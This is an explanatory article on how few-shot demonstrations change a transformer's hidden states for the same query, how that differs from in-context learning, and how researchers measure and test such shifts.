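# How few-shot examples change a transformer's internal representation of the same query, and how that differs from in-context learning

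## What is compared, and what in-context learning means

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It turns each piece of a text into a list of numbers, revises those lists through a stack of layers, and uses the result to compute the probability of each possible next piece of text. People often put a few solved examples before a question because models then tend to answer it better. The examples also change the numbers the model computes for the question itself, even though the question's wording and the model stay the same. This internal change isn't visible in the output. It may sometimes be part of the reason the answer improves, but the internal change and the better answer can each occur without the other.

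Each solved example is a *demonstration*, or shot, and the final input, which the model has to answer, is the *query*. A four-shot prompt contains four demonstrations, and a zero-shot prompt contains none.

### The same query in two prompts

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, study prompts in which arbitrary labels follow short sentences. A four-shot prompt of that kind might run:

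```
The bread was stale and the bill was wrong -> bar
We sang all the way home -> foo
My sister sent flowers this morning -> foo
The train broke down in the rain -> bar
They never answered my letter ->
```

A model that does this task correctly continues with "bar", the label that followed the unpleasant sentences. Nothing in its training tied "bar" to bad news, so the pairing has to come from the prompt. The zero-shot prompt is the last line alone. A researcher runs the model once on each prompt and compares the numbers it computed for the last line in each run.

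Those numbers belong to *tokens*, the units into which the model splits text. A token can be a word or part of one. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Every token starts as a vector, which each layer revises in two steps. *Attention* brings in information from other positions, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron processes each position separately. The vector at one position after a given layer is a *hidden state*. GPT-3, introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), has 96 layers and hidden states 12,288 numbers long.

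Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running sum, called the *residual stream*, as a communication channel between layers. At any depth, it equals the token's original vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. The attention part of a layer consists of many *attention heads* that run in parallel, each with its own pattern of which token positions to read from.

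Training sets the model's *weights*, the numbers that govern all of these operations, and they stay fixed afterwards. The hidden states in a run depend only on those weights and the text in the prompt. So if the word "letter" has one hidden state in the zero-shot run and another in the four-shot run, the text before it must have caused the difference.

That text enters through attention, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. (In the notation of *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the attention matrix is lower triangular, with zeros wherever a token would attend to a later one.) In the zero-shot run, "letter" can attend to the four words before it, and in the four-shot run it can also attend to all the demonstrations. Its starting vector is the same in both runs, apart from any difference due to position encoding. After the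 first attention layer, the two states will differ unless the new contributions cancel exactly, and the later layers then work from different inputs.

### A shift worked out by hand

Elhage and colleagues break the work of an attention head into three steps. The head computes a *value vector* from each token's hidden state. It then takes a weighted average of the value vectors at the positions it can read, using attention weights that sum to one. Finally, it multiplies the average by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

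Take a toy model whose hidden states have two numbers instead of thousands. It has one head, the final matrix leaves vectors as they are, and there is nothing else in the layer. The query token has the state (1, 0) and the value vector (0, 0). On its own it gives all its attention to itself:

(1, 0) + 1 × (0, 0) = (1, 0)

Now place one demonstration token in front of it, with the value vector (0, 2), and suppose that token receives half the attention:

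(1, 0) + ½ × (0, 0) + ½ × (0, 2) = (1, 1)

The *representation shift*, the difference between the two hidden states of the same token, is (0, 1). The first coordinate is still 1, and the second has gone from 0 to 1. The model's weights have not changed. The next layer starts from (1, 1), so from there on the token may attend to different things and pass different information to later tokens.

Suppose instead that the query token has the value vector (1, 0) and the demonstration token has (0, 0). Alone, the query token ends at (2, 0). With half its attention on the demonstration, it ends at (1.5, 0). The demonstration token's value vector adds nothing, but the state still moves because the query token now puts only half its attention on itself. Almost any text in front of a query will therefore shift its state, so measuring a shift reveals little about the task unless we compare it with the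 shift that irrelevant text produces.

If the demonstrations come after the query, the shift at the query's tokens is exactly zero. Those tokens cannot attend to later ones, so every layer computes the same representations for them as it would without the demonstrations.

That restriction can hurt a model's answers, and *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) gets around it by writing the whole prompt twice. Tokens in the second copy can read everything in the first, including what originally came after them. Across seven models answering without step-by-step reasoning, repetition won 47 of 70 comparisons and lost none. On a task that asks for the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the gain did not come from length. The experiments measured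 answers and not hidden states, so the evidence is indirect, but the results fit the idea that the same words become more useful when the model processes them again with the rest of the prompt in view.

### Shift, use and a better answer

Discussions of few-shot prompts tend to run three claims together:

- (a) The query's representation shifts.
- (b) Later layers use the shifted part.
- (c) The demonstrations improve the answer.

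*In-context learning* is the name for (c). Brown and colleagues reported results of this type when they introduced GPT-3, which scored 64.3% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Their definition of the few-shot setting allows no weight updates. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) uses the term more widely, to include instruction following and even much of ordinary language processing as well as few-shot prompting. Most work on demonstrations keeps to the narrow sense, which is improvement on a task that demonstrations cause while the weights stay fixed. A mechanism for in-context learning must therefore explain how that improvement happens, and a measured shift is at most part of the explanation.

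The toy model shows how the claims come apart. Demonstrations moved the query token from (1, 0) to (1, 1). If the later layers compute the answer from the first number alone, the state has shifted and nothing uses the shift. If they do read the second number, and a 1 there pushes towards "bar", the model uses the shift and gets the unanswered letter right. Give it a query about a lovely picnic and the same push produces a wrong answer: use without improvement. (Use without any shift is impossible, since there would be nothing to use.)

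Demonstrations can also improve the answer even when the shift they cause in the representation of the query's words, such as "letter", contributes nothing. The model may represent "They never answered my letter" as unpleasant just as well without demonstrations, and need them only for the label. An attention head at the final arrow could get the label by finding earlier unpleasant sentences and copying what followed them. Such a head would be a looser version of the *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token after it.

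In real models too, two shifts of nearly equal size can go with very different effects on the answer. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, had a set of models sort 204 news items by topic and measured how far demonstrations turned the hidden state at the point of classification. On a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 a right angle, Llama 3.3 70B moved by 0.319 and Qwen3 8B by 0.325. Qwen's accuracy rose from 36% to 73%, while Llama's fell from 58% to 56%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Across the ten models with usable answers, the size of the raw shift correlated only weakly with the benefit (0.20). Ten models on one task are weak evidence for a general law, and Ovcharov ran Llama in a compressed 4-bit version.

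In the opposite case, answers improve while the query's own states stay unchanged, which requires placing the demonstrations after the query. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (Cobbina and Zhou, 2025) tested this placement with five demonstrations and ten models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, average accuracy was 0.34 with no demonstrations, 0.45 with demonstrations after the query, and about 0.69 with the same demonstrations before it. The gain from 0.34 to 0.45 was not statistically significant. If it is real, it must have come through the positions after the demonstrations, where the model produces its answer, because the mask prevents later demonstrations from changing how the model represents the query. The much larger gain from putting demonstrations first is compatible with the shifted query states mattering a great deal, but does not prove it, since moving the demonstrations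 also changes how familiar the prompt's layout is.

Researchers have started to name the difference between (a) and (b). Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation "deployable" in a context if it plays a causal role in the response, and "inert" if an outsider can decode it but the model does not use it. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, make the same distinction between constructing a representation and using it for prediction. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) compares hidden states with no examples and with ten, and warns that the shift between them reflects altered computation but does not show whether the model has successfully adopted a different strategy.

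### How researchers tell them apart

Accuracy is enough to settle (c). For (a), researchers can subtract one hidden state from another or measure the angle between them, but this gives only the size and direction of a shift. To find out what a state contains, they train a *probe*, a simple, usually linear model that tries to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is pleasant, from hidden states. A probe that works on examples it was not trained on shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

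For (b), one has to intervene in the network. *Ablation* replaces a component's output with zero or its average to see what depends on it. Gao and Gao use the average, and they compare ablating each set of heads with ablating random heads from the same layers. This comparison is sensible because removing almost any part of a network may do some damage.

*Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding one from another. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, one about the city of the Eiffel Tower and one about the city of the Colosseum. If copying a state from the first run into the same layer and position in the second changes the answer from Rome to Paris, that state was enough to produce the difference. If the answer doesn't change, the relevant information was somewhere else, so researchers usually repeat the patch across many layers and positions.

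### Which tokens

A few-shot prompt has at least three places where one can examine the model's internal representations, and "the representation of the query" has referred to more than one of them.

The *content tokens* of the query are its own words, here "They never answered my letter". They stay the same while the context varies, so a shift in their representations is the most literal sense in which a model represents the same query differently. Matsutani and colleagues measure representations at such tokens, averaging over every occurrence of a word in the query's observations.

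The *last token before the answer* is the arrow in the example above, or the colon in a prompt that ends with "Label:". The model computes its prediction from the final hidden state at this position, so this state has to change if the demonstrations change the predicted probabilities at all. Finding a shift in the last layer here is therefore close to finding that the output changed. The state at the word "letter" does not have to change when the output does. Ovcharov's measurements come from the last token, as does the *task vector* in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023). A task vector is a hidden state that makes a model do the demonstrated task when researchers insert it into a zero-shot prompt.

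*Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) compares hidden states in Llama 3 and Falcon models with the output of a separate sentence encoder. The match is best at the token just before the label and poor at the label itself. Much of the information a model has computed about a sentence may therefore be stored at the punctuation after it, which is a reason besides convenience to study this token.

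The *label tokens* inside the demonstrations are the words "foo" and "bar" in the first four lines. Because they come before the query, their hidden states are the same whatever query follows. A finding about label tokens therefore concerns what the demonstrations make available to the query. In Gao and Gao's account, these tokens store the type of sentence each label followed, and attention heads at the final arrow retrieve this information.

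Many apparent disagreements in this literature come from comparing different positions in the prompt. One researcher reports that the demonstrations are compressed into a single vector, another that the information is spread over the labels, and a third that the representations of the query's words change. All three can be right about the same model. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) reports two of these findings. For a task that draws on stored knowledge, patching the last position of the query was enough, and a separate experiment patched the answer positions inside the demonstrations.

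### Selection or change

Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognises a pattern from training. It is similarly unclear from the internal evidence whether context selects among computations already in the weights or changes what the model computes. Because the weights stay fixed, a change in computation can only mean that different components act, that they act more or less strongly, or that they act on different input. Any test of the selection account has to specify which of these would count against it.

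## Measurements of the same query with and without demonstrations

The usual measure of a representation shift is one minus the cosine of the angle between the token's two hidden states:

shift = 1 − cos(h₀, hₖ) = 1 − (h₀ · hₖ) / (|h₀| |hₖ|)

Here h₀ is the zero-shot state and hₖ is the state after k demonstrations. The dot product multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results, and the bars stand for a vector's length. The scale runs from 0 for the same direction, through 1 for a right angle, to 2 for opposite directions.

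In the toy model above, a demonstration moved the query token's state from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The cosine between the two states is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the shift is about 0.29. In the other toy case, the state went from (2, 0) to (1.5, 0). The shift there is zero because the cosine depends only on direction, and the state got shorter without changing direction.

Whether 0.29 is large depends on the model, and can also differ between layers of the same model. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) cites evidence that hidden states can crowd into a narrow cone, so that even unrelated words point in similar directions, and that a few very large coordinates can dominate the cosine.

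### Demonstrations against random text

Because almost any text in front of a query moves its hidden states, part of a shift may come from the sheer length of a few-shot prompt. In Ovcharov's experiments the few-shot prompts were five to eight times as long as the zero-shot ones. To separate the effect of the demonstrations from the effect of length, Ovcharov ran each model a third time, with random text of the same length in place of the demonstrations, and subtracted:

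content delta = shift with demonstrations − shift with random text

The experiment tested 12 open-weight models on two tasks, each with seven possible answers: classifying 204 Ukrainian news items by topic and 196 Ukrainian court cases by outcome. Ovcharov measured hidden states only on the news task, at the position where the model is about to answer. The content delta is the shift produced by demonstrations minus the shift produced by random text. It was 0.319 − 0.252 = 0.067 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.610 − 0.087 = 0.523 for Granite 3.1 8B. Random text therefore produced a shift 79% as large as the demonstrations did in Llama, but only 14% as large in Granite. With demonstrations, Granite's accuracy on the news items rose by 23.5 percentage points, while Llama's fell by 2.5.

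| Model | Change in news accuracy (points) | Shift, demonstrations | Shift, random text | Content delta | Random text as share of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 8B | +23.5 | 0.610 | 0.087 | 0.523 | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | +47.5 | 0.451 | 0.205 | 0.246 | 45% |
| Falcon3 7B | +29.4 | 0.327 | 0.103 | 0.224 | 31% |
| Qwen3 8B | +37.3 | 0.325 | 0.106 | 0.219 | 33% |
| Nemotron 8B | +26.0 | 0.277 | 0.064 | 0.213 | 23% |
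| Mistral Nemo 12B | +26.0 | 0.219 | 0.047 | 0.172 | 21% |
| Qwen3 14B | +35.0 | 0.201 | 0.033 | 0.168 | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | +14.7 | 0.157 | 0.017 | 0.139 | 11% |
| DeepSeek R1 14B | unusable answers | 0.295 | 0.179 | 0.116 | 61% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +2.5 | 0.109 | 0.014 | 0.096 | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.5 | 0.319 | 0.252 | 0.067 | 79% |
| Falcon Mamba 7B (not a transformer) | unusable answers | 0.035 | 0.007 | 0.027 | 20% |

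Ovcharov tested whether demonstrations do harm by distorting the model's representations, in which case models with larger shifts should gain less. The results did not support this prediction, as the raw shift had only a weak positive correlation with the gain on news (0.20, p = 0.59). Content delta had a correlation of 0.65 with the gain across the ten models with usable answers (p = 0.043), so models that reacted more to demonstrations than to random text tended to gain more. On the court cases, where the average gain was only 3.4 points against 23.9 on news, the correlation was 0.59 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.074). The share of attention that the last token gave to the demonstrations had almost no correlation with the gain (0.02).

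### How well the result holds up

The 0.20 and 0.65 may not be directly comparable. The 0.65 is a rank correlation, which compares the order of the models, while Ovcharov reports the 0.20 as r, which normally means an ordinary correlation of the values themselves. In the ten rows above, the rank correlations are 0.41 for the raw shift and 0.64 for content delta, and the ordinary correlations are 0.37 and 0.42. Content delta has the higher correlation on both measures, but only slightly on the ordinary one, and neither calculation gives 0.20.

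Ovcharov also writes that leaving out Granite weakens the rank correlation from 0.65 to 0.50. But with the figures in the table, leaving out Granite raises it to 0.86, because Granite has by far the largest content delta and only the seventh-largest gain. Leaving out Llama instead lowers it to 0.51. With only ten models, removing one can raise or lower the correlation substantially.

Several other statements in the paper don't match its data. The abstract attributes 40–79% of the observed shift to length, but only Llama, DeepSeek R1 and Mistral 7B exceed 40%, and the median is about 22%. The text gives Gemma 3 12B the smallest share of content-driven shift, 14%, but the figures in its row give about 88%. The text also describes Llama and Qwen3 14B, the two models that got worse on at least one task, as having the lowest content deltas among the transformers with usable answers, but Qwen3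 32B and Gemma both have lower content deltas than Qwen3 14B. Qwen3 14B's loss on the court cases was also only one answer out of 196.

In the only causal experiment, Ovcharov blocked Llama's last token from attending to the demonstrations in every layer. Accuracy rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, compared with 58.3% when there were no demonstrations. On 204 items, that is seven more correct answers than with the demonstrations visible and two more than with none. These differences are too small to confirm Ovcharov's claim that the demonstrations actively harm this model. The block was also incomplete. The words of the query could still attend to the demonstrations, and the last token could still attend to those words, so information from the demonstrations could reach the last token indirectly.

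A more basic problem is that subtracting one cosine distance from another doesn't isolate the effect of the demonstrations' content. Suppose the zero-shot state is (1, 0), random text moves it to (4, 3), and demonstrations move it to (4, −3). Both new states have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the original, so both shifts are 0.2 and content delta is zero, even though the new states have a cosine similarity of only 0.28 with each other. Comparing the few-shot state directly with the random-text state would show this difference without extra runs of the model.

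Random text is also an imperfect control because, as Ovcharov acknowledges, it differs from real demonstrations in vocabulary and syntax as well as content. A large content delta therefore doesn't show that the model has picked up the task. The model might be reacting to random text as noise, or to real demonstrations simply because they are well-formed Ukrainian news. Ovcharov suggests shuffled demonstrations and wrong labels as finer controls.

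The correlations are positive however one computes them, so the distortion idea is still unsupported. There is still a good case for controlling for length.

### What the example sentences do, and what the labels do

Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) had already included a wrong-label control in *The Geometry of Prompting*, a study of the shape of the representations. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences to classify by sentiment and treated the hidden states of all sentences in one category, such as joy or anger, as a cloud of points. They then measured how easily a linear classifier could separate the clouds.

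Their measure is *manifold capacity*, which is higher when categories are easier to separate. If all the points are projected at random into fewer and fewer dimensions, a flat boundary eventually becomes unlikely to separate one category from the rest. Capacity is the number of categories divided by the number of dimensions at which this happens. For five categories, capacity is 0.1 if they need 50 dimensions and 0.2 if they need only 25. Unlike a cosine shift, capacity depends on the positions of many queries relative to one another, so moving every state by the same amount in the same direction need not make the categories easier to separate.

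Kirsanov and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt: the sentence alone, the sentence preceded by an instruction listing the categories, and the sentence preceded by 1 to 40 demonstrations. They averaged the hidden states over the words of the sentence itself (the content tokens) and looked at the last token separately.

At the content tokens, demonstrations made the categories clearly more separable in the early and middle layers. The instruction did not, although it also came before the sentence and could have affected it. The researchers then replaced the labels with arbitrary letters, or swapped them consistently so that, for instance, joyful sentences carried the label "Anger". Neither change altered the geometry at the content tokens much. The example sentences seem to reorganise the representation of the query's words, with the pairing of sentences and labels contributing little.

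With swapped labels, the model's accuracy was poor whether measured against the swapped labels or the original ones. But the categories were about as separable at the last token as with correct labels. The information needed to distinguish them was there, but the output layer did not turn it into the labels that the demonstrations called for. Using letters as labels, by contrast, made the categories much less separable at the last token.

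Even with correct labels, favorable geometry did not guarantee accurate answers. Accuracy with five demonstrations ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6 depending on which examples the researchers drew, but capacity at the last token hardly changed, and its profile across the layers was nearly identical in the best and worst runs. Random guessing among five balanced categories would score 0.2, but any answer that wasn't one of the category names counted as wrong, so some of the low scores may reflect format more than understanding.

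*Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) similarly found that going from 4 to 24 demonstrations barely changed how separable the queries' hidden states were. Their alignment with the directions that the output layer uses to distinguish labels improved steadily, and accuracy improved along with it.

Two further results from Kirsanov and colleagues make it hard to treat the change at the content tokens as the mechanism of in-context learning. First, demonstrations of one task also made the categories of another task more separable at those tokens, though by less. For example, sentences labelled by topic helped to separate sentences by sentiment. This looks like a general response to similar sentences in the prompt. Second, soft prompts, which are vectors placed before the query and trained while the model's weights stay fixed, gave higher accuracy than demonstrations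 without the characteristic rise in separability in the middle layers. The model can therefore do this task well without reorganising its representations of the query's words, although that reorganisation may still contribute when the prompt consists of demonstrations.

The main experiments were repeated on Gemma 2 2B and two public datasets. The experiments did not intervene on the geometry, so they show how accuracy and separability diverge, but not whether one depends on the other.

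### Straighter paths

Another approach is to measure how hidden states change from one token to the next. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, treat the states of successive tokens at one layer as points along a path. They subtract each state from the next to get the steps of the path, then measure the angle between consecutive steps. A path through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) has an angle of 0°, while one through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) has an angle of 90°. *Straightening* is the average angle at the first layer minus the average angle at a later one. The hypothesis is that a straight path makes the next state easier to predict, because the model can extend the line.

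In the middle layers of Gemma 2 27B, the path of the model's internal representations through ordinary prose became straighter, but much less so when the words were shuffled. Random walks over a grid of words showed a similar effect. As the context got longer, the path through a short test sequence became straighter and the model's preference for valid next words grew. The correlation between straightening and this preference was 0.87, but it was computed from averages at only five context lengths.

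Few-shot prompts broke the pattern. In prompts with lines such as "Q: Latvia" and "A: Riga", the researchers measured each part separately:

- The path through the question became *less* straight after the first example and then stayed about the same.
- The path through the repeated template before the answer straightened steadily.
- The path through the answer did not change.

On a set of riddles, the path through the answer became less straight with eight examples in the prompt. The clearest straightening in the few-shot prompts occurred in the boilerplate, where the next token is predictable from the format alone. Someone who averaged over the whole prompt could easily mistake this for the model learning the task. The analysis of the few-shot tasks covered only sequences that the model answered correctly, so it can't show whether straighter paths go with better answers. Hosseini and colleagues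 conclude that models use different strategies for different kinds of context. That is plausible, but they did no causal tests, and the data fit equally well with a single strategy that this measure doesn't detect.

### When the shift is the same for every query

A context that tells the model something general, such as which rule is in force, might shift the representations of different queries in the same direction. Zeng and Wang (2026) tested this in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* with a guessing game. The model sees one of four invented words, such as "baf" or "zir", answers "left" or "right", and then sees the outcome. Occasionally, all the correct answers reverse without warning. A player who understands the game can switch all four answers after one mistake, while a player who has memorised each word's answer separately must relearn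 all four.

Zeng and Wang divided the sessions of 11 Llama and Qwen models according to whether the model made this leap. A classifier could identify the word the model was processing almost perfectly in both groups (0.992 without the leap and 0.994 with it). The groups differed in how the models represented the hidden rule. Subtracting a word's average hidden state under one rule from its average under the other gives the representation shift for that word. On a scale where 1 means that the shifts for different words are parallel, the score was 0.407 in sessions without the leap and 0.495 in sessions with it. The effect was strongest in the higher layers.

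This is a useful refinement of the cosine shift, because two contexts could move every word equally far but in unrelated directions. Both states come after a long history of trials, though, so this does not compare zero-shot with few-shot prompts. Larger models also made the leap more often, so some of the difference between the groups may reflect model size.

Zeng and Wang also tested for a causal effect by training the models to make the shifts parallel, without training them to predict the answers. The proportion of sessions with the leap rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. Constraining the higher layers raised accuracy on the first test after a switch by 0.206, compared with 0.048 for the lower layers. This is evidence that parallel shifts can help. But the training signal depended on which rule applied, so it may also have taught the models to track the rule. The training also changed the models'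 weights, so the results are weak evidence about what the original models were doing.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

The measures so far summarise a whole cloud or path. Another method is to choose a single direction that seems to represent a property, such as whether a statement is true, and measure where the same words fall along it in different contexts. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Gemma 3 27B.

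Researchers gave the model simple yes/no questions, added the answer "Yes" or "No", and recorded the hidden state at the answer. They trained a linear classifier on those states to find a direction that separated true answers from false ones. For each new question, they then calculated a margin by subtracting the false answer's score from the true answer's. If the true answer scores 3 and the false one −2, the margin is 5. If a conversation changes those scores to −1 and 2, the margin is −3, meaning the false answer now scores as more "factual" than the true one.

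In a very short prompt, the user announces that it is opposite day, and two worked examples follow in which the model gives false answers. The announcement mostly removed the separation between true and false answers, and the examples reversed it. This might only mean that the direction had represented "the answer I am supposed to give", which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore trained a new classifier on states from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to find a direction that tracked the truth in both.

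This more robust direction reversed too. The margin for questions about the model's consciousness became negative after a conversation in which the model discussed that subject, as did the margin for questions about chakras after a conversation in which it endorsed their spiritual power. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's answers also changed, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to zero on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on the general questions.

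Replaying a script written by someone else had much the same effect as the model's own conversations. Science-fiction stories had a much smaller effect. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the representation flipped back and forth with each change of speaker. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign of role-play rather than a lasting change in what the model believes. The 12B version of Gemma 3 showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4B version showed very little.

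Few-shot and zero-shot states are hard to compare because a direction found in one context may not mean the same thing in another. If a probe trained on zero-shot states gives different readings on few-shot states, the property may have changed, or the model may encode the same property differently. Matsutani and colleagues had this problem: their probes for few-shot states failed on zero-shot states, even though the average shift between the two, which they call the shot vector, was nearly perpendicular to the directions the probes relied on.

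Lampinen and colleagues measured the model's states after the answer was in the prompt, so their main experiments can't show that the reversed direction affects the model's output. In a separate test, they found a different direction in the states just before the answer and pushed the states along it. On the chakra questions, the push made "yes" more likely in an empty context but less likely after the chakra conversation. On the consciousness questions, it had the same effect in both contexts, so the reversal can happen but doesn't always.

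### Similar states, different predictions

Scott and colleagues ask how much a small distance between hidden states can matter. In GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 32B, they compared the hidden states of ambiguous words in two contexts, such as the "mouse" that a cat chases and the wireless "mouse" that needs new batteries.

In all three models, the cosine distance between the two states peaked in the middle layers and then fell. In Qwen, the median was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle ones and 0.42 in the late ones. The next-word predictions, however, kept moving apart and differed most in the late layers. For layers before the last, the researchers got predictions by applying the model's output matrix early, a technique called the logit lens. The late states are still far from identical, and Llama's late distance of 0.48 equals its early one, so "convergent" in the paper's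 title is a rather strong word.

To check that the late states still carried the distinction, Scott and colleagues used activation patching to swap them between contexts. After a swap in the late layers, about 95% of the model's ten most likely next words matched those from the context that supplied the state. Much of this overlap is automatic, because the prediction at a position comes from the final hidden state there. Swaps in the middle layers are better evidence, because later layers can still attend to the original context and could in principle undo the change. Those swaps gave an overlap of 66–79% for words with unrelated meanings, compared with 23–34% in the early layers.

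Scott and colleagues compared their ambiguous pairs with reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", and found much smaller distances between the reordered sentences. But those share all their words, while the ambiguous pairs share very few. A better control would use the same *sense* of a word in two unrelated sentences. In a few of the ambiguous pairs, such as "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", the hidden state at the ambiguous word must be identical because the text up to and including that word is identical.

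Similar states can lead to different predictions. For example, the states (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) have a cosine distance of about 0.0002, but they give opposite answers if the output layer depends only on whether the second number is positive. Cosine distance weights every direction equally, while the rest of the network does not. With a good control, measuring distance can show that demonstrations moved a query's state and that other text of the same length would have moved it less, or somewhere else. An intervention is needed to determine whether the move affects the answer.

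## Words rearranged by a random walk, and whether copying explains it

When a word's context changes in ordinary text, a researcher can measure that its hidden state moved but not whether it moved to the right place, because it is hard to say what the new state should look like. In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inventing a context whose structure they knew exactly.

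They took common words with no obvious connection, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", and placed them at random on a 4×4 grid. Then they generated a random walk. At each step the walk moves to a random neighbour above, below or to the side, and the word there becomes the next word of the prompt. The resulting text has no grammar and never mentions a grid:

```
apple bird milk sand sun plane opera ...
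```

The model has to continue the walk. Any grid neighbour of the last word is correct, so the score is the total probability the model gives those neighbours. If the last word is "apple", which sits in a corner next to "bird" and "house", and the model gives those two words probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, it scores 0.7.

Each step of the walk shows one permitted move, much as a demonstration shows one correct answer, though this prompt has no separate demonstrations and no query. One can also compare the model's representation of the same word early and late in the walk.

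### The grid in the hidden states

The hidden state at any one occurrence of "apple" depends partly on the words just before it. To smooth this out, Park and colleagues averaged each word's hidden states at a given layer over the latest 50 tokens. Each of the 16 words appears only about three times on average in 50 tokens, and some may not appear at all, so they ran a batch of 16 prompts, one starting from each word.

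That gives 16 average vectors, each 4,096 numbers long in Llama-3.1-8B, the main model. To plot them in two dimensions, the researchers used the first two components from principal component analysis. The first component is the direction along which the vectors vary most, and the second is the direction at right angles to it that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

Early in the walk, the plotted averages do not form a grid. With enough context, the averages at layer 26 of 32 roughly match the grid, with neighbours close together and opposite corners far apart. The same happens with a hexagonal lattice and with words on a ring. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were still close together at layer 6, as one would expect of two fruits, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching their positions on the ring. Smaller Llama and Gemma models gave similar results.

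A flat picture of such long vectors can mislead, so Park and colleagues also computed a number, the *Dirichlet energy*:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ |hᵢ − hⱼ|²

Here hᵢ is the average hidden state of word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the graph and 0 otherwise. The sum therefore adds up the squared distances between neighbours and ignores all other pairs. If three words lie on a line A-B-C and their states are the single numbers 0, 1 and 3, the energy is 1 + 4 = 5, counting each link once. (The formula as written counts each link in both directions, which doubles every value and changes no comparison.)

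Low energy can also be misleading, because a model that gave every word the same state would have zero energy. The words stay distinct in the pictures, which rules that out. Measuring energy after rescaling the states to a standard spread gave similar but noisier curves.

As the walk got longer, the energy fell, reaching its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues infer that the model reorganises its representations first and that this "allows the model to perform well" on the task. The timing would also fit a single process that produces the grid as a side effect and the right answers a little later.

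### When the words already have an order

Models can easily represent unrelated words in a new arrangement. Days of the week are different because models already represent them as a ring, from Monday round to Sunday. Park and colleagues shuffled the days into a new ring and filled the prompt with pairs of neighbouring days from this new ring.

The familiar ring stayed in the first two principal components, and the new one appeared in the third and fourth, the only two where the energy fell. Yet the model, which at first predicted each day's usual neighbours, stopped doing so and, with enough context, followed the new ring. So the arrangement most prominent in a plot of the hidden states need not be the one that determines the output.

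David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, got a different result when they stated the new order as a rule instead of having the model infer it from a walk. They used a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, to compare the distances between the days' hidden states with the distances in each order. In a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, the correlation was 0.87 for the new order and −0.03 for the usual one. Llama-3.1-8B, the model used in the graph-tracing work, did not form the new arrangement, and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model kept the usual ring.

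The two results are compatible because David and Fomin read the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. At the day's token, their Gemma model still had the usual order, and the new order replaced it only towards the end of the sentence.

### An idealised copier as the baseline

Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours on the grid. A model could therefore do well by recalling which word came after "apple" last time, without any map of the grid. Park and colleagues considered this possibility and called it the memorisation solution.

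They modelled it with a formula. Suppose that the copier answers perfectly once it has seen the current word before and scores zero otherwise. With n words, each equally likely at every position, the chance that a given word has appeared in a context of length l is:

p = 1 − ((n − 1) / n)ˡ

With 50 words, a copier that needs one earlier sighting would reach 64% accuracy after 50 tokens and 98% after 200. A copier that needs two would reach 26% and 91%. The researchers compared both curves with Llama's accuracy on a ring of 50 words and a grid of 25, and neither fitted. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then, from a fairly definite point, much faster.

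The mismatch rules out two perfect copiers, but a real copier would be imperfect. It might give little probability to a successor that has appeared only once, and high probability only after several appearances. On hexagonal lattices, Llama was generally less accurate than both idealised copiers, as expected of a poor copier. The formula also treats the words as independent draws, whereas a random walk tends to stay in one part of the grid for a while before it reaches another.

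### The energy-minimisation account

Park and colleagues propose that the grid forms because the model in effect optimises its states for low Dirichlet energy. They prove that if a set of states minimises this energy while staying spread out enough not to collapse to a point, its first two principal components are the graph's *spectral embedding*, a standard way of drawing a graph from its connections alone.

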